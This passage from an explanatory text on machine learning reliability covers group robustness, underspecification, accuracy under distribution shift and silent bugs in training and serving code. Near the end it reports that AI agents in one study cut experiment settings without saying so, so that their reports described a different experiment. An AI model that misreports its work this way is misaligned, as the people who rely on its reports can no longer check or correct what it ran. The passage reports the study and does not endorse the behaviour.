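|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |

Training for the average prefers model 1. A method called group distributionally robust optimisation instead looks for the parameters θ that minimise the loss of the worst-served group,

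min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. It prefers model 2. In practice, the training program raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss and then adjusts the parameters.

This counters shortcuts because a shortcut gives wrong predictions for identifiable groups of people. A network that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia will underestimate the probability of the disease in pneumonia patients at NIH, who made up less than 1% of the combined data. If these patients are treated as a separate group, the network has to detect their pneumonia from something else.

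Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training a model to minimise its loss in the worst group often fails with large networks. These networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and there is no worst group to favour. With a much stronger penalty for complexity, or with early stopping, the method raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

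Someone must also define the groups and label the training data by group, which requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, and nobody would have thought to group X-rays by colour scheme. When a group is very small, giving it a high weight makes the model more likely to memorise its few members, which again leads to fitting noise.

### Specialised methods against plain training

Weighting groups is one of many methods proposed for making models work in unfamiliar places. Some penalise a model if its internal representations differ between training sites, and others look for relations that hold at every site. Papers that introduce such methods usually report better results than plain training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled data.

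Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested these claims in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared plain training with specialised methods on seven collections of images, each drawn from several sources, and tested every model on a source left out of its training. All methods used the same kind of network and got the same amount of tuning. None of the specialised methods beat plain training by more than about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

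Part of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's explanation is test-set reuse. If researchers choose a method's settings by looking at results on the supposedly unseen source, that source is no longer unseen. The comparison is also unfair if they tune their own method carefully but run plain training with default settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a proposal for a new method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose the settings without access to the new source.

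Later work has found some exceptions. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged the parameters a network passes through during training, which makes the result less dependent on where training stops. On five image collections of the same kind, this improved accuracy on unseen sources by an average of 1.6 points over earlier methods. The gain is modest, and the technique uses no information about the sources.

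In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) found that equalising group sizes, by discarding or reweighting examples, gave about the same accuracy on the worst-served group as more elaborate methods. Knowing which group each example belonged to helped most when choosing between trained models. A hospital with limited time would therefore probably gain more from labelling a few hundred difficult cases for validation than from adopting a complicated training method.

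## Models that score the same in testing and behave differently in use

A team may train one design ten times, get ten models with practically equal scores on the held-out test, and release whichever finished first because the scores give no reason to prefer another. If the models would behave differently in use, the team has left an important decision to chance.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "underspecification" for cases where one pipeline can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. The term comes from mathematics, where an equation such as x + y = 10 has many solutions and only a further equation can single one out. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a gap between the requirements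 developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital may want its model to work on next year's scanner, but developers train and test it only for correct predictions on this year's.

### How it differs from a mismatch

Models also fail because the training data do not match the setting of use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Like the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs, the ink was a shortcut that came from the doctors' judgement and would be missing in use. The model with the best test score has to rely on the ink, so retraining will probably produce the same defect.

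In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, some of the top-scoring models would work well in use, but training does not favour them over the others. Retraining with a new random seed may remove the defect or introduce another. A team can choose the best-behaved of several equally scoring models without lowering its score on the held-out test, whereas a skin model that ignores ink will score lower.

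### One epidemic curve, three forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues show the problem in a simulated epidemic. In a population of N people, let S be the number who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. Everyone else has recovered. Then

dS/dt = −βSI/N and dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D,

where D is the number of days a person stays infectious, and β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if nobody were immune.

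Early in the epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this rate. If it is 0.2 a day, cases double every three and a half days, and every pair of β and D with β − 1/D = 0.2 fits the counts equally well.

These pairs predict very different peaks. Let s = S/N, i = I/N and R = βD, the number of people one infected person would infect in total if nobody were immune. Dividing the equation for I by the equation for S gives

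di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs).

At the start s is about 1 and i about 0, so the solution is i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. Infections peak when di/ds = 0, which happens at s = 1/R. The share of the population infected at the peak is therefore

1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate, β − 1/D | R = βD | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
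| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

All three models would score the same on held-out days from the same early period. Case counts begin to distinguish the models only once many people are immune. When 5% of the population has caught the disease, the models' growth rates are 0.14, 0.18 and 0.19 a day, which could still be hard to tell apart in real, noisy counts.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting value of D determined which pair of β and D the fitting program returned. They had generated the data from the same equations they fitted, so the bad forecasts did not come from choosing the wrong model. Identifying the right pair requires information from outside the case counts. For example, if doctors find that patients are infectious for about 5 days, β must be 0.4 and the peak about 15%.

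### A thousand genetic scores

The same thing happens with real data and simple models. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit some variants together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects the trait. Developers usually group these variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from UK Biobank, a large British health study, changing which variants they kept.

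All 1,000 scores performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Scores that used the standard rule for picking variants did slightly better than those that used random picks on the British data, but no better on the non-British data. Some variants that occur together in one population probably do so less often in another, so a variant that only accompanied the real cause stops being useful.

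A low correlation is not surprising, because the scores on the British data were so close that their order may have been largely luck. But a developer with only British data would have had no other way to compare the models.

### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test to reveal such differences:

- A stratified evaluation splits the ordinary test data into groups, such as age bands, and compares performance between them.
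- A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred images.
- A contrastive evaluation alters individual inputs and checks how each prediction responds. Perturbation tests are of this type.

Stratified evaluations need no new data, but their results for small groups are imprecise. Shifted evaluations produce an average that can hide which inputs cause errors, while contrastive evaluations show the effect on each input.

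To look for underspecification, the team trained the same design repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the models scored alike on the held-out test and then compared them on stress tests. This resembles Yu's stability principle, with the seed as the arbitrary choice. Widely different scores on a stress test suggest underspecification. If all the models do equally badly, the inputs may be hard or the training data may not match them.

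### Fifty image models

To test how models handle images unlike their training data, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image model, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model first trained on 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The damaged images come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted copy of ImageNet, at the highest severity. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

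| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged ones. If their accuracies followed a normal distribution, the best of the 50 would get about 25% of pixelated images right and the worst about 14%. Accuracy on undamaged images did not predict which copies would do well on damaged ones. The larger model was much more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed. The spread was small for both models on images with changed brightness and on ObjectNet, so underspecification matters much more for some changes than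 for others.

Some of the variation in test accuracy between seeds is noise from the limited number of test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image model 60,000 times and found that some seeds differed by more than a percentage point in test accuracy. But the quarter of models that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so picking the best seed by test score would have gained almost nothing.

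Jordan then estimated how much of the variation among 1,000 ImageNet models was real. The standard deviation was 0.03 points on familiar images and 0.26 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. This supports the idea that models trained with different random seeds perform almost equally on familiar data and less equally on other data, although 0.26 points would rarely matter in practice. Jordan could not explain why the variation grows when the data change.

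### Medical and language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but the team estimated that chance alone would produce so large a difference in spread less than 1% of the time. Two copies gave similarly accurate probabilities for the four familiar cameras but not for the new one.

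The evidence from a skin model is weaker. Ten copies of the model differed more from one another on some skin types than on the test data as a whole. Chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types the team examined. For the remaining type, the probability of so much variation by chance was 3%, which is not very striking given that the team tested four types.

Researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using American veterans' records and three designs with five random seeds each. All scored similarly on the held-out test. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both can be clues to how worried the staff were. Performance fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in seed, decisions changed mostly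 for different patients or at different times. Kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carried some medical information, which could explain a general fall in performance, but not why one version was far more sensitive than another.

Language models had the same problem. The team trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then trained 20 versions of each copy to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models matched human ratings about equally well. To test for stereotypes, the team had each model rate how similar sentences such as "a doctor is walking" were to "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". Across the models, the correlation between gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how much today's models vary.

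### From test score to deployment

The case for releasing a model on the strength of a held-out test runs roughly as follows:

1. The model scored well on the held-out test.
2. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new data from the same source.
3. A model that performs well on that source has learned relationships that also hold in use.
4. Therefore the model will perform well in use.

A large, untouched test set is enough to support the first two premises, but premise 3 fails. It fails in the skin cancer example because the model must use the ink to score high, and in the epidemic example because a model can score high whether its forecasts are good or bad.

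Often at least one high-scoring model has learned the right relationships, but the pipeline may return a different high-scoring model, so the team needs evidence about the particular model it plans to release.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The strongest objection is that premise 3 works well in practice. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. In many cases the two accuracies were almost perfectly correlated. The linear relationship that Recht and colleagues had found for rebuilt image collections also appeared for satellite photographs from later years and, less tightly, for wildlife photographs from new cameras.

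Miller and colleagues measured the fit after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the new ImageNet images and 98.4% on the satellite photographs. Changing the design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models only along the line. On this evidence, the main way to improve a model's performance on unfamiliar data is to raise its ordinary test score.

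This is good advice for a team choosing between models with 80% and 90% accuracy, if the line holds in the new setting. It doesn't help a team choose between ten models that all score 90%, because the line predicts the same result for each. Where the fit is nearly perfect, the choice hardly matters for average accuracy, but it is hard to know beforehand whether the fit will be that close in a new setting.

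Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern themselves. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, the task is to say whether a section of a slide contains tumour tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from a new one. The line also fitted poorly when they added a simple kind of random noise to images, although it held for artificial fog.

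### When the line breaks down

Accuracy on unfamiliar data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in the Camelyon17 dataset by comparing versions of one network whose final layer had trained for different lengths of time. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because those studies pooled networks with different random seeds and compared them at only one stage of training. The pattern was clearest among models deliberately trained to differ from one another, which few developers would do, but the researchers also found it to varying degrees in four of five other datasets using ordinary training methods.

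Teney and colleagues suggest plotting each model's accuracy on familiar inputs on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs on the vertical axis. A rising line suggests a mild shift. A vertical line means that models with the same test score perform differently on unfamiliar inputs, which is underspecification. A falling line means that features that raise the test score reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, as the ink did.

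When training labels are wrong, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right answer. With correct labels, models that did better on familiar images also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones. This trend reversed when the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and let the models memorise them. Stopping training earlier restored a weaker positive trend. Real labels are rarely that bad, but in a simpler simulation with noisy labels, more training data improved accuracy on familiar data and reduced it on unfamiliar data.

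Average accuracy can also hide cases where models that score higher on familiar data do worse on most of the unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. On the remaining quarter, the models with higher familiar accuracy did better by enough to make the overall correlation positive.

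A computer search had picked the subset to make the correlation as low as possible, so a negative figure alone would be weak evidence. But Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation with models that were not used in the search, and random subsets kept a positive correlation. The subsets found by searching varied widely in size, and the smallest was 6% of a collection of drawings and photographs. The correlation also stayed positive for models that handle both images and text and had no special training for the task. The researchers do not count this as robustness, because those models may have seen all of the images before or none of them.

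### Claims that one model beats another

Variation between seeds also weakens claims that one design is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, examined this for medical imaging. One common task is to outline an organ or tumour in a scan, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with an expert's outline. The usual standard error of the difference between models A and B on n scans is

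SE = √[(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B) / n],

where s_A and s_B measure how much each model's score varies between scans, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores. Sanchez and colleagues add δ_A² + δ_B² under the square root, where δ is the standard deviation between seeds.

The added terms do not shrink as the number of scans grows. With their typical values (s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01), a lead of 0.8 points on 1,000 scans would keep the chance of a false claim below 5% if seeds made no difference. With variation between seeds, the lead must be about 2.5 points, and an unlimited number of scans would lower this only to 2.3. Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that a convincing claim needs a lead of more than 3 points.

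That may be too strict for large test sets. Sanchez and colleagues took δ from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation between seeds may be noise from the small sample. Jordan shows that on a yes-or-no task, equally good copies of a model will still differ in test accuracy, with a variance of about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. With a 20% error rate and 100 cases, the standard deviation is 3.2 points. Most of this noise would disappear in a larger test, but the formula keeps δ the same regardless of test size. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate false claims on large test sets. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by training each design several times, but a hospital that receives a single model still needs to test that model.

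### Choosing among equal scorers

D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements until the pipeline no longer leaves important behaviour to chance. A team can use stress tests to choose among models with the same test score, or build a requirement into training. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and its held-out performance stayed the same. Averaging the predictions of all the copies often improves the ordinary test score, but the average includes the bad copies, so it may not do better on stress tests than a carefully chosen copy.

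In the image and language experiments, a model's performance on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its performance on another. A hospital therefore needs tests for the changes it expects, such as a new camera or a different mix of patients, and enough data for each test. If it trains 50 copies of a model and keeps the one that does best on 287 photographs from a new camera, that copy's score will be partly due to luck. The hospital needs further photographs from that camera to measure how well the copy really performs.

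## Programming errors in machine learning and why many go unnoticed

A model may do badly on photographs from a new camera because an underspecified training pipeline happened to produce a version that handles them poorly. A good model may also do badly because its code misreads the new camera's files. If the code swaps the red and blue channels, for example, the model still returns a diagnosis for every patient, so the error can go unnoticed.

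An error that stops a program usually produces a message naming the line that failed. With a silent error, programmers have no such message to start from.

### Sorting errors by place and symptom

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) developed a classification of errors that later studies build on. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 people who build neural networks. They found 375 examples of errors specific to neural networks and sorted them into five groups: the model's structure, its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to library functions. They then surveyed another 21 developers about 15 types of error. For each of 13 types, at least half of these developers had encountered the error.

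In the written sources, the most common error was an array of the wrong shape, which normally stops the program. Interviewees most often reported a missing preparation step, which normally lets the program keep running. Errors in training came up four times as often in interviews as in the written sources. Humbatova and colleagues had expected this, since posting a question online rarely solves such problems. Most later studies count public bug reports, so they probably understate how common silent errors are.

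For a whole pipeline, it is useful to sort errors by where they lie and whether they stop the program:

| Place | Error that stops the program | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Text arrives where the code expects a number | The code puts an image's colour channels in the wrong position |
| Model definition | The sizes of two layers don't match | The code defines a layer but never uses it |
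| Training loop | The model doesn't fit in memory | The optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, misses some of them |
| Libraries and compilers | The library doesn't support the processor | The compiled model returns different numbers from the original |
| Serving | The server crashes when a request includes a certain option | The server applies a setting to every layer instead of some |

One of Humbatova's interviewees, who described the colour channel error, did not understand how the program had run at all. The unused layer and the incomplete optimizer are examples from *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a set of quick checks for such mistakes. In both cases the rest of the network still learns, so the loss falls and training looks normal.

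### Errors in a team's own code

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives an example from data preparation. The task was to average a measure of magnetic activity from three files of hourly readings. The files had no header row, so a standard reading function took the first row of data as the column names. When the code merged the files, the table grew 260-fold. Every step ran without an error message. Two automatic checks exposed the problem by detecting the growth in rows and a jump in missing values in the column used to match the files.

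Errors in the model itself can be equally hard to see. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the others. *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 errors in networks that use attention, 292 of which concerned the attention mechanism itself. Of these, 64% had obvious symptoms such as a crash, 22% were silent, and 14% appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. Silent and delayed symptoms were about twice as common as in a sample of older network designs.

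A quarter of the attention errors involved the mask, which stops some parts of the text from influencing others. A faulty mask can give a model access to the words it is meant to predict. In another case, a default setting turned off a distinctive feature of the language model DeBERTa, making it work like the older BERT.

### Errors in libraries and compilers

Most teams rely on libraries such as PyTorch for the mathematics of neural networks, so an error in the library can make a team's correct code produce wrong results. PyTorch includes a compiler, which translates a model into faster instructions for a particular processor. Apart from small rounding differences, the compiled model should give the same outputs as the original.

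*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed cases in which the compiler produced incorrect results without warning. About 38% of the bugs came from translating individual operations, 34% from managing memory and 20% from capturing the model's sequence of steps.

The largest subgroup, 22% of the total, involved operations that overwrite a value in memory instead of making a new copy. Suppose x is 3 and y is another name for the same place in memory. If the code doubles x in place, y should also become 6. A compiler that fails to track that x and y share memory may continue with y = 3, and every later step that uses y will use the wrong value.

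Among 296 PyTorch issues marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 were cases where the compiler silently produced wrong outputs, almost as many as its crashes. These figures don't show how common silent errors are among all bugs, because developers may prioritize them for being silent. The damage can still be large. One compiler bug prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

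Silent errors can also survive for years in widely used software. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 previously unknown silent errors in PyTorch, 74% of which were over three years old.

The mistakes are often small. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 bugs in software that spreads a language model over many processors. In 48% of cases, the fix took ten lines or fewer. One bug caused a program to load the same prompts repeatedly during training.

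### Errors in serving

Large language models need special software to answer many users quickly. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five such programs. Overall, 65% of the bugs caused a crash, including almost every installation bug. Of the bugs that appeared while the model was running, 55% caused a crash and 18% produced wrong or unexpected output.

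Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, looked only at silent errors. They analysed 70 resolved issues in vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, and found four root causes:

| Root cause | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serving framework | 30.6% | The logic that organises requests and computations |
| Model implementation | 25.5% | The serving program's own version of the model's design or settings |
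| Kernels | 24.5% | The low-level routines that do the heaviest arithmetic |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors build up although the logic is correct |

These shares don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so the researchers probably counted some issues under more than one cause. The last group also may not consist of programming errors. In one case, no line of the code was wrong in itself, but someone had chosen a number format with few digits. When the program added up many numbers in that format, the accumulated rounding changed the model's output.

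The most common symptom, in 44% of cases, was a lower score on standard tests while the text still looked acceptable. This happened with Google's Gemma 3, in which some layers limit attention to a window of recent text. The serving software vLLM applied that limit to every layer, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30%. When a user asked for the total cost of a food order, a reference version of the software gave $29 and vLLM gave $100. Developers spent months on wrong explanations. In 2025, Anthropic also had errors in the software that serves its Claude models.

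### How training hides a mistake in units

Suppose a logistic regression predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, and each kilogram of body weight adds 0.02 to the sum s inside the formula. An 80 kg patient's weight then contributes

0.02 × 80 = 1.6.

Now suppose that a mistake in the code converts all weights to pounds, although the column still says "kg". There are 2.2046 pounds in a kilogram, so this patient's weight becomes 176.4. Training finds whatever parameter fits the records best, which is now

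0.02 / 2.2046 = 0.00907.

The patient's weight contributes 0.00907 × 176.4 = 1.6, as before. Every prediction and the held-out test score stay the same. The error does no harm as long as patients' weights are also entered in pounds after deployment.

The result is very different if the training data are in kilograms and only the serving code sends pounds. The parameter is then 0.02, and the patient's weight contributes

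0.02 × 176.4 = 3.53.

In this example, the error adds 1.93 to the log-odds of deterioration, which multiplies the odds by e^1.93, or about 6.9. A patient whose predicted risk should be 10% gets 43%. The error is larger for heavier patients, so it also changes how patients rank by risk. The held-out test can't reveal the error if it runs on the training team's data and never uses the serving code.

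The opposite mismatch may be harder to notice. If the model was trained on weights in pounds but receives them in kilograms, the same patient's weight contributes only 0.73, and a risk of 10% becomes about 4%. Nurses would probably notice many false alerts sooner than missing alerts.

### What training can and cannot absorb

The same reasoning applies to other mistakes. Let x be the correct inputs, g(x) what the faulty code turns them into, and f the model that training would have produced from correct data. If the error is present throughout, training can find another model, f*, such that

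f*(g(x)) = f(x) for every x.

If the error appears only in use, the program computes f(g(x)) instead, and nothing compensates for it.

Training can fully compensate for an error only if the faulty code loses no information and the type of model is flexible enough to undo the change. A logistic regression can undo a change of units or a constant offset by adjusting its parameters. A decision tree can undo any distortion that keeps the values in order, because it can move its split points. Even when both conditions hold, changing the units can slightly change the model, because a penalty for complexity usually falls more lightly on a parameter of 0.00907 than on one of 0.02.

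Training can only partly compensate when information is lost. If half the patients' weights are recorded in pounds and half in kilograms, with no units marked, the number 176 could mean a patient who weighs 176 kg or one who weighs 80 kg. The best available parameter for weight is then a compromise between the two units, and the model makes less use of weight than it could.

Leakage is a mismatch in the other direction, because it raises the test score with information that is missing in use.

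Mismatches between training and serving arise easily because teams often write the data preparation code twice. One version processes years of records at once, and the other handles a single patient within seconds. The two may round differently or fill in missing values by different rules. Programmers may also rewrite a whole large language model to make it faster. The Gemma 3 error was a mismatch between training and serving, because the model had been trained with the window in only some layers.

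### Do tolerant models make errors matter less?

If training compensates for many mistakes and the test score exposes the serious ones, programmers can arguably ignore the rest safely. The weights recorded in pounds seem to support this, since correcting them would not improve any prediction.

But these errors are harmless only while nothing else changes. If a second hospital starts using the model and sends weights in kilograms, as the column name specifies, the model will underestimate its patients' risks, even though nobody at that hospital has made a mistake.

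A small average loss can also hide a large loss for a few people. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, but its code misreads the records of those transferred from another hospital, who make up 2% of the total. If accuracy for them falls to 40%, overall accuracy becomes

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 89%.

Hardly anyone would worry about a one-point drop in accuracy. Jordan found larger differences between copies of a small image model trained identically except for the random seed.

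Even a large drop in score caused by a programming error may look like an ordinary weakness of the model, because nobody knows what score the correct code would have reached. Jahan and colleagues note that the effect of leaving out a scaling factor in the attention formula can look like overfitting. A team might then collect more data, which would not correct the formula.

The effect of a mistake on one dataset is also a poor predictor of its effect on another. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a patient's postcode, with the average outcome in that category. When the averages included the test records, the AUC rose by almost 10 points on one dataset but hardly changed on another, where it was already close to 1.

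Errors can go undetected in test scores even when people are looking for them. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent insert errors into working machine-learning projects and asked other agents to repair them. In projects with ten errors, Claude Opus 5.5 restored scores to an average of 92% of their original level, but it fixed every error in only 3 of 22 projects. It may have made up for the remaining errors with improvements elsewhere. In another example, a label was off by one position, but only in the final predictions. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017, because the validation check did not use the faulty code.

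The argument from tolerance is therefore a reasonable way to decide which known errors to fix first. It is a much weaker reason not to look for errors, since a team can't measure the harm from a mistake it doesn't know about.

### AI agents as programmers

AI agents now write entire machine-learning pipelines. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence that this changes the kinds of errors that occur, but much less evidence about whether it changes how many occur.

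According to *Deep-Bench* (2025), both people and language models write code with logic errors and wrong calls to library functions, but mismatched array shapes are more common in the models' code. A shape mismatch usually stops the program with an error message, so an agent that runs its own code can try again. But *DSAEval* (2026) found that agents often failed to identify the cause and made small edits that didn't help.

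Better models seem to make fewer of these basic mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that errors of logic and meaning become more prominent as models improve. If so, silent errors will probably make up a larger share of errors, even if the total number falls.

One example is leakage, where information from the test data is used in training. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that several pipelines written by AI agents combined the training and test data before rescaling values or filling in missing ones. This is common in code for Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions, where the aim is to score well on a fixed test set. But a hospital needs a model that works for future patients, whose data is not yet available. *MLE-STAR* (2025) tries to prevent leakage by having a language model check the data preparation code and rewrite it if necessary.

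Agents may also change an experiment without reporting it. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published experiments and found problems in 17. Most of these were incomplete, but in 6 attempts the agent had reduced settings such as the number of passes through the training data without saying so, apparently to save computing resources. In such cases the code can run correctly, but the report describes a different experiment from the one the agent ran.

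It is harder to say whether agents make more errors than people. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), an agent that repeatedly checked its own work still made silent errors in 405 of 1,054 data analysis tasks, or 38%. A system with additional checks while the code ran made them in 289. These figures don't include a comparison with human analysts on the same tasks, and many data analyses don't involve training a model.

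*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared coding agents with people in general software, rather than machine learning specifically, using 37,623 proposed code changes from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and quality varied between companies' agents. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs but provides little evidence about silent ones, because developers rarely undo a change unless they notice a problem. The agents studied are also old by now.

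*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) argues that people can't review pipelines as fast as language models produce them, and that libraries should refuse to run steps that would leak data. Reviewers also need the code and logs, not just the finished report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an automated reviewer judged whether research by AI systems contained leakage. It was right 45.5% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing, and 80% of the time when also given the code and logs.

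AI agents can also help repair errors, but they have trouble with silent ones. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, every model they examined in detail fixed a smaller share of the errors that did not lower the validation score than of those that did. The models did worst on the most realistic errors, which were typically plausible but poor choices, such as discarding too many negative examples. Many of the inserted errors came with a code comment giving a sensible-sounding reason for the change.

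## Four programming errors and what they did

Wu and colleagues knew which errors were in the machine-learning projects they asked AI agents to repair. In ordinary work, somebody first has to notice the error. Four published cases, from an investment firm and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, show how people noticed real errors and how long that took.

### An investment model without part of its risk control

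AXA Rosenberg managed clients' money with a quantitative model, a program that chooses investments by calculation. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* reports that an error in the model's code disabled one of the key components for managing risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought fraud charges because people at the firm had concealed the error. According to the SEC (2011), they included Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, who had developed the model.

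A simplified example shows why such an error is hard to see. Suppose a program scores each portfolio by its expected return minus twice the variance of that return, and picks the portfolio with the highest score.

| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation | Score with the risk term | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 10% | 0.07 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | 9% | 25% | 0.09 − 2 × 0.0625 = −0.035 | 0.09 |

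Without the risk term, the program picks B instead of A. Its return forecasts are as accurate as before, so testing them would not reveal the error. If returns follow a normal distribution, B loses 16% or more in about one year out of six. A client who sees such a loss can't tell whether the code is wrong or the year was bad.

AXA Rosenberg's model was more complicated and lost only one component, but its clients were in a similar position. The error cost them $217 million. The firm blamed market volatility for the poor results, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays 242m over quant coding cock up and cover up*. That explanation was believable so soon after the 2008 financial crisis.

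Senior managers learned of the error in June 2009. Rosenberg told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. The chief executive learned of it only in November and started an internal investigation. The firm informed the SEC in March 2010, after learning that the regulator was about to examine it, and told clients in April, about ten months after senior managers had found out.

Better tests might have found the error sooner, but they would not have shortened those ten months. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, said that quantitative managers often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets. This leaves oversight to a few programmers, and nobody outside that group can object. In the settlement, the firm agreed to repay the $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. It also had to hire an independent consultant with expertise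 in quantitative investment to review its disclosures and strengthen the role of compliance staff.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

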